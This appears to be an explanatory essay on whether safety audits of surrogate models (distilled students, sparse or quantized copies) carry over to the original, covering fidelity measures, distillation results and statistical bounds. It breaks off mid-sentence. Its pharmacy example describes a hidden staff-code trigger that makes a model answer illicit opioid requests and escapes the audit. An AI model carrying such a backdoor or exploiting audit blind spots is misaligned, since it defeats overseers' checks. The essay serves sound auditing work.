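# When safety claims about a constrained surrogate transfer to the original model

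## What a surrogate is and what it means for a claim to transfer

A surrogate is a model that an auditor examines in place of the original, the neural network whose safety is in question. An auditor may rely on a surrogate because the original is too large or too tangled to read, because its owner withholds its internals, or because the developer tested a different version from the one people run. In each case, someone establishes a fact about the surrogate and then claims the same of the original. The claim transfers if its being true of the surrogate is a good reason to believe it of the original. Whether it transfers depends on how the two models match and on the kind of claim.

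### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and then fixed, while its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. *Surrogate Fidelity*, a Meta study by Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), describes each logit as the dot product of the final activations with a vector of weights specific to that token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. If the only two tokens are "yes" with a logit of 2 and "no" with a logit of 0, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. An outsider who sees only these probabilities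 can calculate the gap between the logits, which equals the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities, but can't recover the activations that produced it.

A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines features as geometric structures in the space of activations, typically directions, that predict the presence of a concept and causally affect the related behavior. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few active features. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behavior.

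*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. A model trained at OpenAI on Python code has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first signal to locate the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. To check a circuit like this, the researchers froze every other part of the network at its average value and found that the model still did the task. When they froze only the circuit's parts, performance collapsed. For audits, a mechanism is a set of internal steps identified by what changes when someone alters them.

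### Four constrained models, two directions

Every surrogate has some constraint that its original lacks. In distillation, the constraint is usually size. Engineers train a small student network to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher because the student takes less compute to run and may be easier to study. The student can also be constrained to a readable family of models, such as decision trees. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) search for a readable student g of a teacher h by minimizing L(g, h) + λR(g), where L measures mismatch, R penalizes complexity, and λ sets how much fidelity the builder will give up for simplicity.

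A discretized surrogate replaces continuous internal values with a finite set of states, so a reader can list the states and the moves between them. Researchers were already extracting such surrogates from recurrent neural networks in the 1990s as finite-state automata, which have a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them.

Sparse surrogates keep continuous values but set most weights to zero. Each neuron then has few connections, and circuits are small enough for a person to trace. Gao and colleagues trained such models from scratch and, in preliminary work, coupled one to an existing dense model through "bridges", learned maps that translate the activations of one network into those of the other. The bridges sit before each attention block and each MLP block, the two kinds of component that alternate in this design. Gao and colleagues want the sparse model to serve as an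 interpretable replacement for the dense one. Interpretability researchers usually use "replacement model" in a narrower sense, to mean the original model with some components swapped for more readable ones trained to imitate them.

Quantized models store the network's numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. People quantize a model to fit it on cheaper hardware, not to make its workings easier to read. Quantized copies matter to auditors mainly because people run them.

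That last case reverses the direction of the inference. In the first direction, an auditor examines a readable surrogate while the original goes into use. In the second, a developer audits the full-precision model and users run a compressed copy. This is the everyday situation for anyone who runs a language model at home. According to *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026), the file such a user downloads is typically a conversion at 2 to 8 bits per weight, made by a registry's operators or by volunteers, and none of the registries in the study documented a functional test of its files. Here the full-precision model is the surrogate because it is the one somebody examined, and the claim is ultimately about the quantized copy. Since the surrogate in this setting was made first, the names "full-precision model" and "quantized copy" are safer than "surrogate" and "original".

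When a claim is transferred from a readable surrogate to the original, the surrogate may lack something the original has, such as a rare harmful behavior. When the claim is instead transferred from an audited model to a compressed copy, the copy may have lost something, such as a tendency to refuse that depended on small differences between weights. Rule-makers also rely on relations between models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU's code relaxes some publication duties for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

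### The inference and its missing premise

Both directions share one form of argument:

1. The audit shows that claim C holds of surrogate S.
2. S stands in relation R to the original M.
3. Claims of C's kind are preserved under R.

So C is true of M. We can call the first line the audit premise, the second the matching premise, and the third the preservation premise. Audit reports tend to state the audit and matching premises, with figures, but leave out the preservation premise.

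Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a network M to sort incoming messages into "answer", "refer to a pharmacist" and "refuse". An auditor wants to know whether M ever answers a request for opioids from someone without a prescription. She distills M into a decision tree using 10,000 ordinary customer messages, and finds that the tree and M give the same decision on 98% of 2,000 further messages. The tree is small enough for her to check every branch, and none leads to "answer" for such a request, so she reports that M never answers one. In fact, M answers these requests whenever the message opens with a staff code that a contractor left in the training data. No customer message contains the code, so the tree could not learn this rule and the 2,000 test messages could not reveal that it was missing. The auditor's conclusion is false even though the audit premise and the matching premise are both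 true.

The auditor assumed, without writing it down, that high agreement on ordinary messages preserves claims about every possible message. Once she states this assumption, she can either look for a stronger relation between the surrogate and the original or limit her claim to messages like those that customers send.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) warns teams that ship quantized models against using retained quality scores in place of direct safety tests. Teams that do this assume that a copy that keeps its quality also keeps its refusals, which needs its own evidence. Barez and colleagues describe the corresponding problem for readable surrogates, which they call the proxy fidelity problem.

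### What "matches" can mean

The relation R can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the surrogate and the original model give the same outputs on the tested inputs. Vidal and Ferry call such surrogates empirical, because the builder requires them to agree with the original only on a finite set of instances. Most distilled models are of this kind.

A stronger relation is sameness of outputs on all inputs, g(x) = h(x) for every x in the domain. Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate that meets it "faithful". Some simple model families allow this. One algorithm in their survey compiles a whole random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, into a single tree of minimal size with identical predictions. However, even deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, meaning that no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case.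 Modern deep networks are too large for most exact methods of this kind to be applied directly. Some builders compromise by requiring equality only on plausible inputs, those that resemble real data. This is sensible for usability but awkward for safety, because an attacker can pick implausible inputs. The staff code in the pharmacy case, for example, would fall outside any region drawn around customer messages.

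"Same outputs" is also ambiguous when the outputs are probabilities. Two language models may agree on the most likely next token for every input and still differ in the rest of the distribution. If the software samples from the distribution, as chat products commonly do, one model may produce a harmful continuation once in a hundred tries and the other never. Agreement, the share of inputs on which both models have the same most likely output, does not measure that difference, but KL divergence does, because it compares the full distributions and is zero only when they are identical.

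The third relation is sameness of mechanism, which means that the surrogate and the original respond alike when someone perturbs their internals in matching ways. Identical outputs on all inputs don't guarantee this. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with the same input-output behavior may compute it in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through brittle shortcuts. Evidence of a shared mechanism usually covers only part of the model, because researchers establish it for one behavior at a time, such as closing quotation marks.

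Chlenski and colleagues offer a useful level of comparison between matching outputs and matching mechanisms. Their measure, attribution fidelity, tests whether deleting one sentence of the prompt shifts two models' answers in similar ways, and it needs only output probabilities. In their experiments, models that gave the same answer were often influenced by different parts of the input.

### What an audit can claim

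Like relations, claims come in different kinds. An existence claim is a claim that some input produces a behavior, for example that a model will write working malware under a certain prompt. One instance proves it, so an auditor who can query the original can settle the matter by sending it the same prompt. One counterexample refutes a claim that a behavior never occurs, but no finite list of good results proves it. Barez and colleagues make this point about behavioral tests in general, which can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify its absence.

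A rate claim is about how often something happens, such as the model refusing 95% of harmful requests. It is meaningful only for a given distribution of inputs, since changing the mix of requests can change the rate even if the model stays the same. A claim about internals is about how the model works inside, for instance that refusal depends on one direction in the activations, or that the network contains no circuit for deception. The claim that there is no deception circuit is the hardest to support because it is both a never-claim and a claim about internals. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to write that they found no such circuit among the components they searched, and to specify the search.

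When a surrogate's relation to the original model holds exactly, logic determines which claims transfer. If the two models give identical output distributions on all inputs, every existence claim, never-claim and rate claim about outputs transfers. If they are known to match only on a tested set, an existence claim transfers when the input that reveals the behavior is in the set, a rate claim transfers only for that set, and a never-claim weakens to "never on these inputs". A claim about internals transfers only if the models' mechanisms match in the part of the network it describes, which identical outputs do not guarantee. Real surrogates seldom meet any of these relations exactly, so whether the preservation premise holds for them is an empirical question.

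### Fidelity to which questions?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a formal account that makes this dependence visible. Its title recalls a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got "significant" brain responses from a standard analysis. The paper proposes to treat every explanation of a network as a surrogate model, in a broad sense that takes in circuits and simple classifiers as well as whole second networks. Three choices define the task: a set of questions about the original, with a weighting μ that says how much each question counts; a class of admissible surrogates; and an error measure D. With q(M) for the true answer to question q about the original, and S(q) for the surrogate's answer, the surrogate's risk is the expected error

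L(S) = E[ D( q(M), S(q) ) ], with q drawn according to μ.

A question may concern ordinary behavior ("what does the network output on this input?") or an intervention ("what would it output if we set this activation to zero?"). Low risk means the surrogate's answers are accurate on average over the questions in μ. Questions outside μ don't affect the risk, and a badly wrong answer to a question with a tiny weight can leave it almost unchanged.

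The paper's worked example shows how much the choice matters. An input X is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and either node alone is enough to ensure this. The candidate surrogates are circuits that keep A, B, both or neither, with every omitted node set to 0. If the only question is which output follows from each input, the circuits that keep A, B or both all have a risk of zero, and only the empty circuit errs, with probability p. A preference for small circuits does not decide between the two one-node circuits, because they are the same size and the system is symmetric between them.

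When questions about interventions are added, only the circuit with both nodes still answers everything correctly. If someone forces B to 1, the system outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit with A alone has no B, so it still predicts Y = X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. The circuit with B alone fails in the same way when someone forces A to 1. The paper gives a general rule for cases where some surrogate answers every question exactly: adding questions can only shrink the set of surrogates that look perfect, and dropping questions can only enlarge it.

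If Y = 1 is a harmful output, the example describes an audit failure. An engineer who trusts the circuit with A alone will disable A and expect the harm to stop, but it will continue through B. Her surrogate matched the original network's outputs perfectly but didn't predict the effect of disabling A.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still miss what matters, even when no one intervenes on the internals. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) examined simple surrogates for networks that predict numerical quantities and found that some closely matched a network's predictions but missed the gains that made the network better than simpler models. An auditor could face a similar problem, because the small part of behavior that a good surrogate fails to reproduce may be the part she is looking for.

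In these terms, the matching premise is that risk is low under some particular μ, and the preservation premise is that the safety claim is settled by questions to which that μ gives real weight. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" for the error of measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. Researchers using its formalism can still choose questions that favor a preferred surrogate, but they should declare the choice so that readers can see it as an assumption. Chlenski and colleagues likewise want measures of fidelity tied to a dataset and a claim, and say surrogate validity should be "measured rather than assumed". Following this advice, the pharmacy auditor would write that the tree and the network gave the same decision on 98% of 2,000 customer messages, and that she did not test M on any other kind of message.

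## How closely distilled students match their teachers' outputs

Students distilled from modern networks often match their teachers less closely than the pharmacy auditor's tree matched its network. This happens even when student and teacher share an architecture, which makes a perfect copy possible. In the image and text classification experiments below, agreement on test data mostly falls between 77% and 91%.

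### The training loss and two measures of fidelity

In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, sometimes together with the correct labels. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the loss as a weighted sum:

L = α · L_NLL + (1 − α) · L_KD

L_NLL is the ordinary loss on the correct labels. L_KD compares the student's logits z_s with the teacher's logits z_t:

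L_KD = −τ² Σ_j σ_j(z_t/τ) · log σ_j(z_s/τ)

Here σ_j is the softmax probability of class j, and τ is a temperature that divides the logits before the softmax. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely answers weigh more in the loss and the student learns more about how the teacher ranks them. At τ = 4, the probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 in the earlier "yes" and "no" example become 0.62 and 0.38. The factor τ² keeps the training signal from fading as τ grows. Stanton and colleagues set α to 0 in their main experiments, so their students learned from the teacher alone.

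They measure fidelity by agreement and by KL divergence, each averaged over n test inputs. Average top-1 agreement is

Agreement = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ argmax_j p_t(j|x_i) = argmax_j p_s(j|x_i) ]

The bracket counts 1 when the two classes are the same and 0 otherwise. Average predictive KL is

KL = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j p_t(j|x_i) · log( p_t(j|x_i) / p_s(j|x_i) )

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 and the student gives it 0.62. Both rank "yes" first, so their top answers match, but the KL divergence is about 0.17 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural).

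### Why raw agreement misleads

Two models can agree often without one having copied the other. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained classifiers with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 95% model is right and the 55% model wrong on at least 40% of inputs, so they agree on at most 60%. The 75% model errs on 25% of inputs and the 95% model on 5%, so both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 70%. Judged by raw agreement, the 75% model looks like a better copy of the 95% model than the 55% model does.

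A control experiment can distinguish copying from competence. The experimenters independently train a second teacher, distill a student from it by the same procedure, and compare this control student with the original teacher, whose outputs it was not trained on. If the control student agrees with the original teacher as often as that teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from both models being good at the task. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the control students often matched the teacher nearly as closely as the students trained to imitate it.

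*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) examines cases where the teacher is wrong, in which a competent student should disagree with it. The models classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The study compares each distilled student with the same student trained without a teacher. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes. When two teachers disagreed about a jet that a classifier should reject, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. Distillation evidently passes on some of a particular teacher's errors, which an overall agreement rate can't show.

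### Identical architectures, different predictions

Stanton and colleagues first tested a case where distillation works. They trained LeNet-5, a small early image network, on just 200 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and it reached 84% to 86% test accuracy. With the full training set, every network would have passed 99%, and agreement would have meant little. They then distilled this teacher into a student with the same architecture, using all 60,000 MNIST training digits and up to 697,932 more images from EMNIST, a larger handwriting collection. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits. Since the teacher was wrong on about 15% of them, the student must have copied nearly all its mistakes.

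The same procedure worked far less well on ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-100. The student and teacher again had identical architectures, a setting called self-distillation. The researchers added up to 50,000 synthetic images from a generative network to the distillation data. Agreement on test images rose with the number added but stayed below 80%. With the smaller ResNet-20, agreement averaged 77.2% over ten runs, with a KL divergence of 0.84 nats.

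Results were somewhat better on larger and different datasets. The table gives Stanton and colleagues' figures for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and for IMDB film reviews, which a recurrent network classifies as positive or negative. In some rows the teacher is an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several networks.

| Data | Networks in teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement | KL (nats) |
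|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% | 0.157 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 0.142 |
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| IMDB | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 0.064 |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.052 |

Larger ensembles were easier to imitate, possibly because averaging smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes, but even the closest student in the table differed from its teacher on 9% of reviews. Accuracy alone accounts for part of the agreement, as in the three-classifier example. The first ImageNet pair is accurate enough that the two models would agree on at least 50% of images even if the student had copied nothing.

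### Where the mismatch comes from

Limited student capacity is unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatch, because it also occurs in self-distillation, where the student could match the teacher exactly by using the same weights. Making students deeper raised agreement by at most 2 to 3 percentage points. The problem was not limited to ResNets, as test agreement also never exceeded 85% with VGG-16, an older image architecture.

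Stanton and colleagues next tested whether the distillation data caused the mismatch. Many different students may match the teacher on a limited set of images but diverge elsewhere, which they call an identifiability problem. More varied images should rule out some of these students. With a teacher made of five ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-100, ordinary flips and crops gave 84.5% test agreement at a temperature of 4. Blending pairs of images, the best alternative, gave 86%. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers lowered agreement.

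To test whether students would match their teachers better if distilled on images the teachers had not trained on, the researchers split the CIFAR-100 training set in half and trained teachers on one half. Students distilled on the unused half agreed with their teachers more than students distilled on the teachers' half, but were less accurate. Agreement still peaked at around 85%.

The most informative test measured agreement on the distillation data themselves. A ResNet-56 student trained with flips and crops matched its teacher almost perfectly on these data. Adding 50,000 synthetic images lowered agreement to 95%. Rotations, vertical flips or color changes lowered it to between 80% and 90%, and all three combined lowered it to 60% in self-distillation. These students failed to match the teacher even on images for which they had been given its outputs. Yet the combined changes gave better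 agreement on test images than some milder ones that were easier to fit. Varied data reveal more of what the teacher computes, but they also make the student harder to train.

To see why training stalled, Stanton and colleagues tested self-distillation with ResNet-20. They replaced its normalization layers because, with the usual kind, two networks with identical weights could still make different predictions. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of training images. After 5,000 passes, far more than usual, it reached 83.3%. Switching the optimizer to Adam gave worse results.

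The researchers then started the student partway between random weights θ_r and the teacher's final weights θ_t:

θ_s = λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_r

With λ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a poor solution. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. So a faithful student existed, but ordinary training from a random start did not reach it. Starting from the weights the teacher had *before* its own training did not help. Test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start.

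This remedy is of little use to an auditor, because it requires the original's final weights, and an auditor who has those can run the original itself. It is also unavailable when the surrogate has a different, more readable architecture.

### When a worse copy is a better model

A student can be more accurate than its teacher only if it disagrees with the teacher on some inputs that the teacher gets wrong. In the first ImageNet row, student and teacher disagree on 14.5% of images, and the student is half a percentage point more accurate. In ResNet-56 self-distillation, students trained with few distillation images were more accurate than their teacher, and adding synthetic images raised their agreement with the teacher but lowered their accuracy.

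Stanton and colleagues attribute such gains to regularization, which keeps a network from fitting the quirks of its data too closely. An imperfect copy can miss some of the teacher's errors along with some of its correct answers. Closer matching tends to help more when the teacher is much better than the student could become alone. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, the student's agreement with it and accuracy rose together as the distillation set grew, though the most faithful student was not always the most accurate.

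The amount of data available to the student also matters. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical students on the same fraction of the teacher's data, one on the teacher's outputs and the other on ordinary labels. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the label-trained student reached 35.4% accuracy and the distilled student about 61%. With all the data, distillation added only 2 percentage points. Across datasets and fractions, the distilled students that gained the most accuracy over their label-trained counterparts also gained the most agreement with the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%. They therefore propose revising Stanton and colleagues' conclusion to say that most of the benefit of distillation is associated with matching the teacher, even though a perfect match is unnecessary.

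The two results are compatible. A student with little data has much to gain from copying a teacher trained on more, while a student with the same data as its teacher may gain from departing from it. But part of the newer correlation follows from arithmetic. A student at 35% accuracy can agree with a teacher at 74% (roughly what label training reaches on all of CIFAR-100) on at most 61% of images. That limit rises as the student becomes more accurate, whatever the source of the improvement. Comparing the student with a label-trained twin doesn't remove this effect, but comparing it with a student of an independent teacher would.

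### Final answers from language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) made the largest comparison of this kind for language models in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*. They used three methods to distill students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from larger models in the same family, either Qwen-2.5 or LLaMA-3. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same students on ordinary examples without a teacher. The 19 test tasks covered mathematics, commonsense questions and instruction following. They counted a student and teacher as agreeing when both gave the same final answer, so they measured agreement only on the mathematics and commonsense tasks.

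| Student and teacher | Task | Agreement without distillation | Agreement after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, 14B | MultiArith (arithmetic) | 73.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 0.5B, 14B | AddSub (arithmetic) | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 0.5B, 14B | ARC, easy (science questions) | 66.5% | 70.7% |
| Qwen 0.5B, 14B | ARC, challenge (science questions) | 50.9% | 54.4% |
| LLaMA 1B, 8B | MultiArith (arithmetic) | 62.5% | 71.5% |
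| LLaMA 1B, 8B | GSM8K (multi-step problems) | 12.7% | 14.0% |

Agreement rises in every case in the table, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from imitation rather than higher accuracy. On MultiArith, the 14B teacher was right 96.2% of the time and the undistilled 0.5B student 76.2%. With those accuracies, the two models must agree on at least 72.3% of problems, and they agreed on 73.7%. The three distillation methods raised the student's accuracy to between 86% and 91%, which alone would raise agreement by about as much as the table shows. Larger students gained less in both accuracy and agreement.

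Ramesh and colleagues also tested whether better students agree more with their teachers. They measured this with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between student performance and teacher agreement was negative on all six mathematics tasks, and statistically significant on two, MultiArith (−0.63) and SVAMP (−0.37). On the commonsense tasks it was weak and not significant. They infer that effective students deviate from their teachers instead of mimicking them.

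That reading is doubtful. If "performance" meant plain accuracy, a strongly negative correlation on MultiArith would be odd, because the teacher is right 96% of the time and a student that often agreed with it would almost certainly be right often too. The paper describes student performance as the *improvement* after distillation when it discusses related correlations. If the same definition applies here, the negative correlations may partly reflect that small students improve most and agree least.

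A student can also match its teacher's answers while reasoning differently. Ramesh and colleagues scored how much the wording of the student's written reasoning overlapped with the teacher's. For the 0.5B student on GSM8K, distillation raised the score from 47.3 to 51.4 out of 100. Across students, overlap did not correlate significantly with performance. One student followed its teacher's steps closely but computed 28 × 4 as 56. Another reached the right answer using different steps from its teacher's.

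### Next tokens and on-policy distillation

By 2026, much of the work on distilling language models had moved to on-policy distillation, in which the student generates text, the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at each position, and training pulls the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, Σ_j p_s(j) log(p_s(j)/p_t(j)), which penalizes the student for favoring tokens the teacher gives low probability. One might expect this method to produce closer copies, because the student is corrected on text it generates itself.

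*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of agreement. It compares a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher at 5.24 million token positions in the student's solutions to mathematics problems. Before training, the two models' most likely next tokens differed at 13.93% of positions. Training resolved 35.5% of these disagreements but created new ones equal to 12.9% of the original number, so agreement on the same text rose only from about 86% to 89%.

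The untrained student agreed with the teacher at 86% of token positions but solved only 28.4% of problems, compared with the teacher's 76.9%. A typical student solution ran to about 1,300 tokens, so the two disagreed at roughly 190 positions, and the solution could have gone differently at each. Li, Hou and colleagues tested how much these disagreements mattered by substituting the teacher's preferred token as the student wrote. Doing so at about 90% of them raised accuracy to 74.5%, nearly the teacher's level.

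Many of the disagreements were mild, with the teacher's preferred token ranking second or third for the student in about 63% of them. *SRA* (2026) similarly reports that where the top tokens differ, the student's leading candidates still contain most of the teacher's high-probability tokens. Training resolved only 14.6% of the disagreements in which the teacher's choice was outside the student's top 16 tokens, compared with 37.0% of the rest. Li, Hou and colleagues' loss covered only those 16 tokens, so it never directly raised the probability of a preferred token outside them.

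Students that agreed more with their teachers were not reliably more accurate. In the Llama and Gemma pairs studied, the student sometimes preferred the same token as the teacher but assigned it less probability. Top-1 agreement does not capture this difference.

Looser measures of similarity show larger improvements. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, measured the overlap between the student's and teacher's sets of most probable tokens. In a successful run, overlap rose from 72% to 91%, and the shared tokens carried 97% to 99% of the probability. These figures are not comparable with top-1 agreement, because two models can share all their most probable tokens and still rank them differently. With another teacher, which scored slightly higher on the benchmarks, overlap stagnated and the student did not improve.

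Li, Zuo and colleagues also took a model that reinforcement learning had improved and trained it to imitate its own earlier version. The student lost almost exactly the gains it had made. It fell to the same level when trained to imitate a larger teacher, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student had before distillation. Successful imitation can thus remove an ability, and a teacher's benchmark score is a poor guide to what the student will learn.

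*ResOPD* (2026) tracks fidelity using the teacher's negative log-likelihood on the student's text, which fell from about 0.46 to 0.36 nats per token during training. A lower value means the teacher assigns the text a higher probability. However, the value is the sum of the reverse KL divergence and the student's entropy, or randomness, so it can fall because the student's text has become more predictable, even if the student's distribution is no closer to the teacher's.

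None of these measures is specific to safety. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that compression can change a model's social biases in ways that standard performance scores do not reveal. Working out what an agreement rate implies about rare failures requires a separate calculation.

### Small proxies that predict without matching

Developers also use small models to forecast how a change in training data would affect a large one. They train small proxies with and without the change and assume the large model would change in the same direction. These proxies are not trained on the large model's outputs and need not reproduce them.

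Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested that assumption. They trained language models of several sizes on each of 10 datasets, then measured every model's loss on six test sets. For each test set, they checked whether the training datasets that gave a small model a high or low loss also did so for a 760-million-parameter model. The losses of 57-million-parameter models generally tracked those of the large model closely, although the small models used 175 times less compute to train.

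A proxy can identify the best training dataset for a large model even when its own predictions are much worse. Suppose three datasets give a proxy losses of 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8, and give the large model losses of 2.5, 2.8 and 3.1. The two sets of losses are perfectly correlated, and the proxy correctly identifies the best dataset. On two multiple-choice tasks, HellaSwag and COPA, Khaddaj and colleagues found that proxies tracked the large model well even when their accuracy was no better than random guessing. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, whereas the loss also changes with small shifts in the probability of the correct answer.

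The smallest proxies, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less training compute, tracked the large model poorly on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Predictions for individual SQuAD questions were also less reliable than those for HellaSwag.

A separate test on ImageNet used small image networks to estimate how much each training example affected a large network's predictions. Estimates from networks 1,000 times smaller were almost as good as the large network's own, with a correlation between predicted and actual losses of 0.19 against 0.21. Both correlations are low, so even the large network's own estimates were weak predictors.

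An auditor can use this evidence to support claims about the effect of a change, for example that adding a certain data source will raise the large model's loss on some test, but not claims about what that model will output on a given prompt. Khaddaj and colleagues mention toxicity as something developers might want to forecast this way, but their language-model experiments measured losses on general text and standard benchmarks, in models of at most 760 million parameters.

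## What an agreement figure allows an auditor to infer

An agreement rate limits how much more often the original model can fail than the surrogate, because the difference can't exceed the rate at which the two disagree. This limit is useful when failures are common, but serious safety failures are usually rare, and the disagreement rate is then often higher than the failure rate the auditor wants to rule out.

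### The basic bound

The argument assumes that the input and output together settle whether a model has failed. In the pharmacy example, a failure is the decision "answer" on a request for opioids from someone without a prescription. Whenever the original M fails, the surrogate S either gives the same output, and so fails too, or gives a different one. For inputs drawn from a single distribution, it follows that

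P(M fails) ≤ P(S fails) + P(M and S disagree)

The original model's failure rate differs from the surrogate's by at most the rate at which the two disagree. If a surrogate fails on 5% of inputs and disagrees with the original on 1%, the original fails on 4% to 6%, which is precise enough for many purposes.

Rare failures in M are harder to rule out, because the rate at which S and M disagree adds to the limit for S. Suppose an auditor tests S on 3,000 random inputs and sees no failures. A model with failure rate p passes all 3,000 tests with probability (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that S fails on at most 0.1% of inputs. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n clean tests is about 3/n. If S and M agree on 99% of inputs, the limit for M is 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%. Running 30,000 tests instead would lower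 the limit for S to 0.01%, but the limit for M only to 1.01%, and even a proof that S never fails would only lower the limit for M to 1%.

The agreement rate is an estimate. The pharmacy auditor's 98% came from 40 disagreements in 2,000 messages, and at 95% confidence the true disagreement rate could be as high as 2.6%. If she adds two limits that each hold with 95% confidence, her confidence in the sum may be as low as 90%.

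The auditor can improve on the bound because measuring agreement gave her M's decisions on all 2,000 messages. Her tree never fails, so any failure of M on those messages must be among the 40 disagreements. If she reads all 40 and finds no failure, M has passed 2,000 tests, and the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.15% on its failure rate. An auditor who has only a published agreement rate can't do this.

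### Which disagreements matter

The basic bound treats every disagreement as a possible failure of the original. A finer version counts only the disagreements in which the original does fail:

P(M fails) ≤ P(S fails) + P(disagree) × P(M fails, given that they disagree)

Many disagreements between a surrogate and the original model M are harmless. For example, a surrogate tree may refer an opioid request to a pharmacist when the original network refuses it, or two language models may decline the same request in different words. If one disagreement in 20 is a failure of M, a 1% disagreement rate adds only 0.05 percentage points to the upper bound on M's failure rate.

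Disagreements can cluster on the inputs that matter. If opioid requests without a prescription make up 0.5% of messages, two models can agree on 99% of all messages and still disagree on every one of those requests. The disagreement rate within a class of inputs can be as high as the overall disagreement rate divided by the class's share of all inputs, up to 100%. Here, 1% divided by 0.5% is 200%, so the overall figure doesn't limit how often the models disagree within the class.

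There is reason to expect disagreements to cluster on rare and borderline requests. A surrogate trained by distillation sees few examples of a rare request, so its errors on them barely affect its average loss. Disagreement is also more likely where the original is nearly undecided, such as on requests it only just refuses, because a small change in its scores can then change the top answer. An auditor who wants to make a claim about opioid requests should therefore measure agreement on opioid requests.

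### Long answers, new inputs and sampled text

A chat model's output is a whole answer, but researchers often measure agreement one token at a time. If both models always choose their most likely token, M reproduces S's answer only when the two agree at every position. If they agree on 99% of tokens and their disagreements are independent, only about 0.7% of 500-token answers (0.99^500) will match throughout. For 95% of such answers to match, the models must agree on about 99.99% of tokens.

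Independence is a strong assumption. The same 1% of disagreements could be spread evenly, with five in every answer, leaving no answers identical, or concentrated in one answer out of a hundred, leaving 99% identical. Answers that differ in wording may also be equally safe. It makes more sense to have a judge label each complete answer safe or unsafe and measure how often the two models' labels match. The basic bound applies to these labels as it does to outputs.

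The bound also requires both rates to come from the same distribution of inputs. When the inputs change, the disagreement rate can grow by as much as the largest density ratio, w, which is the greatest factor by which any input has become more common:

P_new(disagree) ≤ w × P_test(disagree)

Suppose questions about controlled drugs make up 2% of the auditor's test messages but 20% of the messages at a new branch. Then w is 10, and a disagreement rate of 1% could rise to 10%. This would happen if every disagreement concerned controlled drugs, because the models would then disagree on half of those questions. The auditor can update the surrogate's failure rate by running it on the new messages, but she can't update the disagreement rate without running the original. For an input that never occurs in testing, such as a message with the contractor's staff code, the ratio is infinite, so the test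 result puts no limit on the disagreement rate.

When a model samples its output, the auditor needs to compare probabilities instead of top answers. Pinsker's inequality converts KL divergence, measured in nats, into a limit on how far the two models' probabilities can differ for any set of outputs A:

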